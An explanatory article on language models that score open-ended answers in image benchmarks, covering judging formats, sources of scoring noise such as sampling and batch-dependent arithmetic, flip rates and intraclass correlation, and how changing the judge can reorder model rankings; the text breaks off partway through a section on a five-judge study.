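# Multimodal language models as judges of open-ended answers: scoring noise and how to test whether a gain exceeds it

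## How a model scores open-ended answers about images

A multimodal language model takes in images as well as text and replies in text. Developers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Many useful questions about images need free-text answers, for example to explain a joke, summarise a chart or say which room on a floor plan is bigger. Human graders can score these answers, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second language model, known as the judge.

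A judge model's scores contain errors. The same judge can score the same answer differently on a second pass, and a different judge may be stricter. Some errors are consistent biases, which repeated scoring doesn't remove. Claims that one method beats another often rest on gaps of a point or two, and whether such a gap exceeds the errors depends first on how the scoring works.

### Why exact matching fails

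VQA Accuracy, the traditional metric for visual questions, needs no judge because it gives a model credit when its answer exactly matches a reference answer that people wrote in advance. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2024) collects cases where exact matching fails. One question asks what a sign is telling the viewer to do or not do. "No entry" and "do not enter" are both right but share no words, so a string comparison marks one wrong when the other is the reference. An answer that partly matches a reference can also get no credit. For a question about the colour of a plane, the references included "white, red, blue", and a model answered "white and red". Human raters fully accepted this answer, but VQA Accuracy scored it at zero.

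Mañas and colleagues sorted, by cause, 400 failures in which VQA Accuracy scored an answer below 0.5 although at least four of five human raters called it correct. In 34% of cases the question had several good answers, in 28% the answer gave more or less detail than the references, and in 21% it used a synonym (a case could have more than one cause). In 8% the human raters had made the mistake. They selected only cases where matching had failed, so the percentages describe the kinds of failure but not how often matching fails.

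Measures of word similarity would treat "the man on the left" and "the man on the right" as nearly the same answer, although they differ in meaning. In the same study, these measures tracked human judgment even less closely than exact matching did. The task requires comparing the meanings of the two answers, which a language model can do.

### The judging formats

Most commonly, the judge compares a single answer with a reference answer and gives it a number, called a pointwise score against a reference. Mañas and colleagues had the judge rate each answer 1, 2 or 3 and converted the ratings to 0, 0.5 and 1. *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0–100, with a prompt stating that the image is missing and that the judge does not need it. A stricter variant breaks the reference into separate requirements. In the benchmark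 from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026), Claude Opus 5 reads the question, the answer, the reference and a short list of criteria, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. An answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them.

Other evaluations show the judge the image instead of a reference answer. The prompt in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), written for the benchmark *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), has the judge analyse the image, use that analysis to assess the response, and then give a score on a scale that starts at 1 ("poor"). The score is still pointwise, but the judge now decides what is correct from its own reading of the image.

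A pairwise judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-Bench*, compared 26 models this way, using a multimodal judge and criteria specific to each question. Hybrid methods show the judge both answers but have it score each one instead of picking a winner. In *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026), GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with vision, receives the image and the answers of an original and a modified model, and scores each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and for detail.

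LLaVA-Bench, one of the earliest benchmarks of this kind, has a format of its own, the relative score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it to test LLaVA, their open multimodal model. The harder of its two versions has 24 images and 60 questions, and each image comes with a detailed description that people prepared. The scoring then runs as follows:

1. The model under test answers the question from the image.
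2. GPT-4, working from text alone, answers the same question from the description. Its answer is the reference.
3. GPT-4, again without the image, reads the question, the description and both answers, and gives each answer an overall score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

Over all questions,

relative score = 100 × (mean score of the model's answers) / (mean score of the reference answers).

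A copy of the scoring script, *summarize gpt review*, averages the model's scores and the reference scores separately, then divides the first average by the second. If the model scores 4 and 10 on two questions where the reference scores 8 and 10, its relative score is 7/9, or 77.8%, whereas averaging the two separate ratios would give 75%. A relative score of 100% means the model matched a GPT-4 that had read a description, and a model can in principle exceed it. Because the judge also scores the reference answers, an unusually harsh score for one of them raises the model's relative score.

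### Judges that read and judges that see

The formats differ in what the judge must get right. A text-only judge with a reference has to decide whether the model's answer and the reference amount to the same answer. It doesn't have to interpret the image, but every fault in the reference carries over into its judgments. If the reference omits a dog in the corner of the image, a model that correctly mentions the dog may lose credit, and the judge has no information that could correct the error.

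Short answers are easy to compare with a reference. *Faithful GRPO* (2026), which presents a training method for spatial reasoning, used a small text-only model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, as its judge, mainly so that "a car" would count as "car" and "Y" as "Yes". When GPT-5 rescored all the answers, the two judges agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.997, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa measures only agreement, and both judges could be following the same bad reference, but the result suggests that the choice of judge hardly matters when the reference is clear and the answer is short. Long answers leave more room for disagreement.

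A multimodal judge without a reference has to work out from the image whether the answer is true, which can be as hard as the original question. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 14 such judges on 180 answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke invented details. In the baseline condition, where answers came without a supporting argument, the judges on average rejected only 42.4% of the wrong answers, and they also rejected 23.3% of the right ones. GPT-5.4 rejected only 35.4% of the wrong answers, so small open models do not explain the result. The small open model Qwen3-VL-2B rejected the most wrong answers, 66.7%, but it also rejected 60.7% of the right ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of the wrong answers and 9.5% of the right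 ones. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

Removing the image from a judge that has no reference answer makes its scoring worse. According to *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), the judge then cannot check correctness and relies on how informative the answer looks. Calling a judge "text-only" is therefore too imprecise, because it doesn't specify whether the judge has a reference. A text-only judge can be very dependable with a good reference, but without one it guesses from style.

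### MM-Vet step by step

*MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), released in 2023, is a small example of the whole procedure. It has 200 images and 218 questions that draw on six abilities, including recognising objects, reading text and doing arithmetic, often several at once. Every question has a reference answer. The judge, GPT-4 (version gpt-4-0613), received only text.

Its prompt opens with a brief instruction to compare the reference with the prediction and give a correctness score from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. A table follows, with columns for question, reference, prediction and correctness. The first seven rows are worked examples, which is what "few-shot" means. Five of them concern an equation whose solutions are −1 and −5. The prediction "x = 3" gets 0.0, either solution alone gets 0.5, and both together get 1.0. "−5 or 5" also gets 0.5, so the extra wrong solution doesn't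 lower the score there. The other two rows explain a meme about the misleading names of Iceland and Greenland. An explanation that notes the mismatch between names and landscapes but misses the joke about trust issues gets 0.4, and a complete one gets 1.0. The last row holds the new question, its reference and the model's answer, and GPT-4 fills in the blank correctness cell.

The examples stand in for a written marking scheme. Yu and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human scores, both on a 0–1 scale, for one system's answers to 138 questions that can be graded objectively. GPT-4's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.063 with no examples in the prompt and 0.042 with all seven. The average difference for keyword matching was 0.273.

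The benchmark total is the average over questions, expressed as a percentage:

S = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N,

where sᵢ is the score on question i and N is the number of questions. With N = 218, one answer that moves from 0.0 to 1.0 adds 0.46 points to the total, and a change of one tenth on a single answer adds 0.046.

For MM-Vet, Yu and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely one, but the scores still varied. The team therefore ran the judge five times over each model's answers and reported the average total with a ± figure, such as 23.8 ± 0.6 for LLaVA-7B. A year later, *MM-Vet v2* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used the same procedure for the successor benchmark's 517 questions and again reported that GPT-4 varied at temperature 0. The LLaVA-Bench script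 was not set up for repeatable scores. A copy, *eval gpt review bench*, calls gpt-4-0314 at temperature 0.2, with a programmer's note that the best setting was still to be worked out.

Both papers call the number after the ± a variance, but the MM-Vet evaluator's code computes a standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and stores it in a column headed "std". A reader who took 0.6 to be a variance would infer a standard deviation of 0.77 and overestimate the spread between runs.

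The judge behind a current score may also differ from the one in the paper. *MM-Vet* has an online evaluator, hosted by its authors, where anyone can upload a model's answers. Its page now has a menu for choosing the judge, including GPT-4.1, which is free to use on the authors' account. The maintainer, whyu, added this option in a recent update to *MM-Vet_Evaluator*. A difference between a total from GPT-4.1 and a published total from gpt-4-0613 may therefore partly reflect the change of judge.

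### Noise, bias and standard error

Running a judge several times shows how much its scores vary between runs, but not whether they are consistently too high or too low. In the invented example below, a judge scores the same three answers in three runs. The second column gives the score each answer deserves, which in practice takes careful human grading to determine.

| | Deserved score | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean of runs | Standard deviation | Mean minus deserved |
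|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Answer 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Answer 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Total, 0–100 | 43.3 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 3.3 | +20.0 |

The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number. The standard deviation is the typical distance of single values from that mean. For R runs with totals x₁ to x_R and mean m, it is

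s = √( [(x₁ − m)² + … + (x_R − m)²] / (R − 1) ).

The scores for Answer 1 are noisy because they scatter around the correct value, and averaging recovers it. The scores for Answer 2 are biased, meaning that they err in one direction and averaging over many runs does not remove the error. All three are identical and wrong, so anyone who mistook repeatability for accuracy would trust them the most. The scores for Answer 3 are both noisy and biased.

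The standard error measures how much the average varies. If someone repeated the exercise many times, with three new judge runs each time, the standard error would be the standard deviation of the three-run means. For independent runs it is s/√R, here 3.3/√3, or about 1.9 points. A hundred times as many runs would reduce it to about 0.19, but the mean would still be near 63.3, which is 20 points too high.

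LLaVA-7B scores 23.8 ± 0.6 on MM-Vet over five runs, so the standard error of its mean score is about 0.3. The evaluator's code divides by R instead of the R − 1 in the formula above, so the true spread is slightly larger than 0.6. The standard error reflects only variation in the judge's scores, because the answers, the questions and the judge model are the same in every run.

Scores may also change by more than that range. In *Score change*, a post on the evaluator's discussion page, the user jh-parking reported that a file of LLaVA-1.5-7B answers scored 31.1 in total, then about 28.3 a few weeks later. The person who replied blamed apparent problems with the copy of gpt-4-0613 hosted on Microsoft's Azure service. This is one user's report and nobody confirmed the cause, but the drop of 2.8 points is several times the largest ± in the MM-Vet paper. Five runs on either day might not have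 revealed the change, because they could have agreed closely with one another.

Which steps are repeated can matter more than how many times they are repeated. When Liu and colleagues had LLaVA generate new answers to the LLaVA-Bench questions in each of three runs, its relative score was 67.3 ± 2.0. When they had GPT-4 judge a single set of answers three times, the score was 66.7 ± 0.3. Three runs are too few to estimate either spread precisely, but reporting only the smaller one would have made the result look more stable than it was.

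Bias distorts a comparison of two methods when it affects their scores unequally. If a judge scores every answer 20 points too high, the excess cancels in the difference between the methods. But a judge that scores long answers too high inflates the score of whichever method writes longer answers, and rerunning the evaluation will not remove the resulting gap.

Suppose method A scores 30.0 on MM-Vet's 218 questions and method B scores 31.5. The gap equals a little over three answers moving from entirely wrong to entirely right, or about 33 answers each gaining a tenth of full credit. These two scores alone don't show that B is the better method.

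## Why the same judge gives the same answer different scores

When the same judge scores the same answers again with the same prompt, the scores can change. This variation, called judge noise, could explain part of a 1.5-point gap on MM-Vet. One cause is the deliberate randomness in how language models write, which users can often switch off. Scores still vary with it off, because of how the provider's computers run the model and because software sometimes fails to read the judge's verdict.

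### Randomness in the judge's writing

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a number for every possible token. The software converts these numbers into probabilities and draws a token at random. At temperature T, a token with the number yᵢ has the probability

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ/T) / [exp(y₁/T) + exp(y₂/T) + …].

Suppose a judge is about to write its score, and the only likely tokens are "7", with the number 2.0, and "8", with 1.5. At T = 1 the judge writes "7" 62% of the time and "8" 38% of the time. At T = 0.5 the split is 73 to 27, and at T = 0.1 it is 99 to 1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest number.

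Many judges write an explanation before the score, and chance differences in the explanation can also change the score. One different word near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning. When the judge then writes the score, it may assign nearly all the probability to one value, yet reach a different value in the next run.

### What remains at temperature 0

Even when the software always picks the most likely token, which should make every run identical, a model's answers can vary. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at 0 and the random seed fixed. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15% between a model's best and worst runs. The task was text-only, and the models were answering questions, not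 judging.

The wording varied much more than the chosen options. On a logic task with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o picked the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but wrote identical text for only 36.8%. On college mathematics, it picked the same option every time for only half of the questions. Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs were less stable, which matters for judges that write long explanations.

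The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token. Doing them in a different order shifts the results slightly, which can change the top-ranked token if two are nearly tied. The outputs of two runs may then differ from that token on.

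The order of additions can change from run to run because servers process many users' requests together, and their software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the result of a matrix multiplication can change when the same row of numbers is part of a larger batch. When the same multiplication was repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the result was identical each time. This challenges a common earlier explanation, that results vary because the processor's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

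Thinking Machines then asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the team installed software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Nothing else changed, so batch-size dependence caused the variation on that server. The fix slows generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS, the group behind another popular serving system, SGLang, built on this work to offer a repeatable mode, described in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

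Atil and colleagues got identical outputs from Llama-3-8B when they ran it on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations, but they could only speculate about hosted models. Most judges run on commercial services, where outsiders can't repeat this experiment. One possible cause of the variation is expert routing. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks, called experts. If requests in the same batch compete for places at an expert, another user's request could change which experts process the judge's token. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) lists this as one of several rival hypotheses. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) still treats it as unproven, along with the possibility that providers send requests to different versions of their hardware.

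Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and fixing the order of additions was enough to make its outputs identical. Expert routing therefore doesn't have to add variation of its own, although a commercial server may handle routing differently.

### Verdicts lost on the way

Even a consistent judge's scores can vary if the evaluation software can't find the verdict in its reply. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to compare two answers and then write "A", "B" or "tie". About 24% of its replies contained no readable verdict, sometimes because the model repeated itself until it hit the 4,096-token limit before giving one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no such failures with the same prompt. Ayyagari suspects that the very small reasoning budget he set for Gemini caused the failures, so the 24% rate probably isn't typical of the model.

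If the software records a missing score as zero, an answer worth 0.8 can score 0 in one run and 0.8 in the next. If it discards the question, the average covers a slightly different set of questions each time. Ayyagari addressed this by making the provider's interface enforce a fixed format with a separate field for the verdict. In the main study, at least 99.8% of verdicts were then valid for every judge and benchmark.

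### Flip rate and intraclass correlation

Researchers measure the instability of pairwise verdicts with a flip rate, which they define in two ways. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it as the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict. Ayyagari defines it as the share of all pairs of runs that disagree with each other. If seven of ten runs favour answer A and three favour answer B, the flip rate is 30% by Yagubyan's definition. By Ayyagari's it is 46.7%, because 21 (7 × 3) of the 45 possible pairs disagree.

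The invented example below extends this to ten comparisons, each judged ten times.

| Comparison | Verdicts over ten runs | Runs outside the majority | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nos. 1–8 | 10 to 0 | 0% | 0% |
| No. 9 | 9 to 1 | 10% | 20% |
| No. 10 | 7 to 3 | 30% | 46.7% |
| Mean of all ten | | 4% | 6.7% |

With many runs, Ayyagari's version ranges from about equal to Yagubyan's when verdicts split evenly to nearly double it when dissent is rare.

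Eight of the ten comparisons never changed, which the average doesn't show. Ayyagari therefore also reports the share of comparisons that changed at least once, here 20%, and the conditional flip rate, which is the average over those comparisons alone, here 33.3%. The product of the two is the overall 6.7%. More runs give each comparison more chances to change, so these two figures are comparable only between studies with the same number of runs.

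For pointwise scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between answers and not from differences between runs. The version called ICC(2,1) describes the reliability of a single run:

ICC = σₐ² / (σₐ² + σᵣ² + σₑ²).

Here σₐ² is the variance between answers, σᵣ² the variance from some runs giving higher or lower scores overall than others, and σₑ² the remaining noise. Suppose that over ten runs each answer's score has a standard deviation of 0.9, that no run scores higher overall than another, and that the answers' average scores have a standard deviation of 1.8. The ICC is 3.24 / (3.24 + 0.81) = 0.80. If the answers were closer in quality, so that their average scores had a standard deviation of 0.9, the ICC would fall to 0.50 even though the judge was just as noisy. A low ICC can therefore mean that the judge is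 noisy or that the answers are similar in quality.

### Why the benchmark mean is steadier than its parts

Write the score of answer i in one judge run as sᵢ = mᵢ + eᵢ, where mᵢ is the average this judge would give the answer over very many runs and eᵢ is the noise in this run. Let the noise have the variance σ² for every answer and be independent from one answer to the next. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of N scores has the variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The standard deviation of the benchmark mean is therefore

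σ / √N.

If a judge's repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.9 on a ten-point scale, the mean score over 200 answers has a standard deviation of 0.9 / √200, or about 0.06. The difference between the mean scores of two methods, each judged once, has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 0.09.

If something affects a whole run, such as a change on the provider's side, the errors are not independent, and averaging can't remove the component they share. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the errors of any two answers would raise the standard deviation of the mean from 0.06 to 0.11, and adding questions could not bring it below 0.09.

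For the same reason, verdicts can flip often while the total hardly changes. If 5% of verdicts differ between two runs of a benchmark with 500 pairwise comparisons, 25 verdicts have changed, but changes in opposite directions partly cancel. If each direction is equally likely, the net change is typically √25 = 5 wins, or one percentage point of the win rate. The flips are also concentrated in close comparisons, where a small change in the judge's reasoning can change the verdict.

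A point is still enough to reorder two methods that are half a point apart.

### Four judges at temperature 0

Ayyagari's text-only study from September 2026 measured how much this noise affects a ranking. Four judges each assessed the same fixed set of answers from ten models, repeating the assessment ten times at temperature 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the principal judge, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four judges are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

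In two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. In the third, MT-Bench, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, so a flip means a change in which of two models scores higher on a question, including a change to or from a tie. Each flip rate in the table is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. The MT-Bench rates cover only the first question of each two-part conversation, because the judges saw the second without its context.

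| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Mean MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | 7.64 |

On the pairwise benchmarks, flip rates ranged from 0.13% to almost 10%. Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and its conditional flip rate on those was 39.6%. The conditional rates of all four judges were between 34% and 40%, so the judges differed much more in how many comparisons had changing verdicts than in how often the verdicts flipped on those comparisons.

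Haiku was by far the most consistent judge. Small judges were also consistent in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which compared 12 judge models on text-only tasks with three prompts and five runs at temperature 0. The lowest agreement across runs was 95.54%, and the small Gemma2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o.

A flip rate describes a judge together with its prompt, its output format and the answers it compares, though Ayyagari treats it as a property of the judge. In his pilot, Haiku compared the answers of two related Gemini models on 80 Arena-Hard prompts and had a flip rate of about 2.9%, over twenty times its rate in the main study. The pilot used a different pair of models and a free-text verdict instead of a fixed format, and either difference may have contributed.

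Ayyagari also didn't prevent the provider from returning stored replies to repeated requests. Stored replies would hide noise, so the true rates may be higher, and Haiku may have looked steady partly because some of its replies were stored.

Most of the noise averaged out. No judge had a model beat the reference answers in one run and lose to them in another. Gemini's sets of the top one, three and five models were the same in all ten runs. The Sonnet judges were less stable. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. Haiku's top five differed in at least 36%, despite its very low flip rate, because two models were almost tied for fifth place and a few flips could swap them.

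One of the model orderings that changed between runs with Gemini as the judge reversed about as often as the flip rate predicts. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and their order reversed in four of the ten runs. A flip rate of 5.29% over 805 prompts implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for the difference between two models in a single run, so with a true gap of 0.3 points, the order should reverse in a little over a third of runs.

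Even so, many neighbouring ranks remained unresolved. Ayyagari tested them with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by drawing a new set of prompts from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and picking one judge run for each. He did this 20,000 times and counted two neighbours as unresolved if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the draws. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved on Arena-Hard and four of the nine on AlpacaEval 2. Across all judges, the count ranged from two to seven.

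Pairs were left unresolved mainly because the number of prompts was limited. When Ayyagari redrew only the prompts and averaged each judge's ten runs, the number of unresolved pairs was almost the same, and adding judge noise left at most one more unresolved. With the prompts fixed, judge noise alone still made three or four of the nine pairs on Arena-Hard hard to separate, but most of these were already in doubt because of the limited number of prompts.

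Replacing the judge changed the rankings more than rerunning it did. Ayyagari listed 15 orderings that one would expect from the models' generations, product tiers or public rankings. Twelve held in every Gemini run, but only eight held in every run of every judge that assessed them. On Arena-Hard, the Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 judges ranked about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite order. In one disputed case, only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. That could be bias towards its own model family, but a length limit had cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and the judges may have penalised incomplete answers differently.

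### Close pairs and majority votes

Yagubyan's June 2026 study, also text-only, covers fewer questions but repeats each one far more often. The judges were two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 tasks, each judge compared the same two answers 50 times at temperature 1 and also scored each answer separately 50 times. Each trial sampled a new output from the judge and a new order for the answers.

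On average, 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the majority for their task. By Ayyagari's definition, the rate would be between 14% and 27%. The average depends heavily on a few tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 tasks exceeded 20% for each judge. The highest rate was 56%; it can exceed 50% because a tie counts as a third verdict.

These figures describe a hard case. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so a benchmark with clearer differences should have fewer flips. Some of the 13.6% may also be position bias rather than judge noise, because the order of the answers was shuffled. With shuffling, a judge that always prefers the first answer would split its votes about evenly and appear extremely noisy, although its behaviour would be perfectly predictable.

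At temperature 0, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Random sampling thus explains most of GPT-4o-mini's flips but less than half of GPT-4.1-mini's. The comparison is approximate because Yagubyan ran only ten trials per task at temperature 0, and using fewer trials somewhat underestimates this kind of flip rate.

The pointwise scores were also noisy. The standard deviation of a single answer's score across trials was about 0.6 points, larger than the average gap between the two answers, which was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Nearly all the answers were good, and this narrow range of quality probably lowered both ICCs.

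Majority voting over several runs can make a judge's verdict more consistent. If a judge picks answer A in 70% of runs, the majority of three runs picks A 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven runs 92%. If it picks A in only 55% of runs, the majority of eleven runs picks A 63% of the time.

Yagubyan measured the effect by checking how often the majority of a smaller sample of votes matched the majority of all 50. On average, one vote matched 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, and eleven 95%. The 14 easier tasks needed three votes to reach 95%, while the 15 harder ones needed 15 votes to reach 90%. It would therefore take fewer runs to judge everything a few times and add more only where the votes split than to judge every comparison many times.

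Like averaging, voting doesn't remove a judge's bias, or the differences between judges and between prompts. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 tasks, a kappa of 0.51. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and tested ten tasks with both judges, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

### Repeat checks in multimodal benchmarks

Published checks on multimodal tasks are smaller, and most report only how much the average scores changed. These checks rescore fixed answers, so they measure judge noise but not answer noise.

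*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice harmful intentions in conversations about images. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored the same outputs from five models three times, rating safety awareness and helpfulness from 1 to 5 in two types of conversation. The standard deviations of the average scores across the three runs ranged from about 0.003 to 0.066. The scoring guide mentions captions, so the judge may have relied on descriptions of the images.

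*MiroEval* (MiroMind Team, 2026) evaluates research assistants that write long reports, some based on images and documents the user supplies. In three judge runs on the 30 multimodal tasks, the overall scores of four systems had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the ranking was the same each time. MM-Vet reported a similar ± of 0.6 for LLaVA-7B with a much older judge.

Two recent benchmarks also published the spread for single items, so it can be compared with the spread for averages. In *ReFigBench* (2026), models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, and GPT-5.4 scored all 10,000 results three times. The average for each model set-up moved by at most 0.4 points. Single-task scores had a typical standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.8 points, around ten times as much, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) between 0.78 and 0.89. The ranking of set-ups stayed the same except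 for two that were never more than 0.13 points apart.

*GREP* (November 2026) used a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score computer-generated rooms. Over five runs on 12 rooms, the median standard deviation for a room was 2.9 points, and one room's scores spanned 17.2 points. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was still 0.92 because the rooms differed greatly in quality. With one evaluation per room, *GREP* treats differences under about 4 points between models' average scores as within the noise. A second judge rescored six of the rooms, with a median standard deviation of only 0.1 points.

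Other papers measure how often a judge repeats its decisions. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) uses a judge to assess errors in multimodal models' solutions to school exam problems. Across three runs on 200 solutions at temperature 0.6, the judge's decisions agreed more than 91% of the time. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which evaluates software agents and doesn't involve images, compared two runs of GPT-5.5 on 941 decisions about whether an agent had met a requirement. The runs differed from each other on 3.29% of the decisions, almost as often as they differed from a human grader (3.61% and 3.40%).

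How much this noise matters depends on how far apart the methods' scores are. The text-only benchmark in *MÖVE* (2026), which tests models for German public administration, had GPT-4o mini score 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores, ranges meant to contain the true average in 95% of repetitions, were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. They were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, so *MÖVE* recommends reading its ranking as broad tiers.

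## What changes when the judge model or its prompt changes

A result can repeat when the same judge scores the same answers again but not when a different judge scores them. Yagubyan therefore defines a judge's consistency and its agreement with other judges as separate properties.

### Shifts that cancel and shifts that don't

In the invented example below, Judge 2 is stricter than Judge 1 by an average of 8 points in both cases.

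| | Method A | Method B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, Judge 1 | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Case 1, Judge 2 | 52 | 54 | +2 |
| Case 2, Judge 1 | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Case 2, Judge 2 | 54 | 52 | −2 |

In Case 1, Judge 2 scores both methods 8 points lower, so B's lead doesn't change. In Case 2, it scores A 6 points lower and B 10 points lower, and A takes the lead. Such an unequal change is an interaction between judge and method. Write the score of method m under judge j as

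s(m, j) = μ + a_m + b_j + c_mj,

where μ is the overall average, a_m the method's advantage averaged over judges, b_j the judge's leniency towards all methods, and c_mj the extra credit or penalty that this judge gives this method. The gap between the methods is then

s(B, j) − s(A, j) = (a_B − a_A) + (c_Bj − c_Aj).

Leniency cancels but the interaction doesn't. More questions under the same judge only measure the combined gap more precisely.

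*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) compares a small multimodal model with its strongest competitor on 17 benchmarks. The absolute scores depended on the judge, but the small model led by an average of 2.7 points with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, 2.9 with GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 with GPT-5-chat. Some of the benchmarks use fixed scoring rules instead of a judge, which made the average lead steadier.

In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models accept false premises about an image, replacing Qwen3.5-Flash with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge lowered Qwen3.5-Plus's score by 0.78 points and Seed-2.0-Lite's by 4.55. The gap between the two models changed by almost 4 points. Seed-2.0-Lite often corrected the false premise but then gave the position of some other object, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted such mixed answers less often.

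Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the interaction between judge and method with nine judges on text-only benchmarks. If this interaction has variance σ_c² across judges, and J judges err independently, then the gap between two methods has a standard deviation of √(2σ_c²/J) even with unlimited questions. With one judge and a 0–5 scale, the smallest gap significant at the 95% level was 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement Anand found in published papers was 0.28.

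One of the nine judges was deliberately weak, and the interaction mattered less among the six current judges. The limit also applies only to claims about judges in general. Showing that B scores higher under one named judge requires only that judge, although readers usually want to know more than that.

When the judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the interaction variance fell to roughly a hundredth of the variance between systems. A judge that only picks the better answer has no scale to apply differently to different methods. But Anand tested only 11 systems, and another pairwise study found that the choice of judge still mattered.

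### Five judges against human votes

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, November 2026) compared five judges with human voters. Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, the prompt and the analysis code before collecting the main results. The text-only data were 4,000 votes on nine models in 33 pairings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Each judge saw the answers in both orders, and its verdict counted as a tie unless it picked the same model both times.

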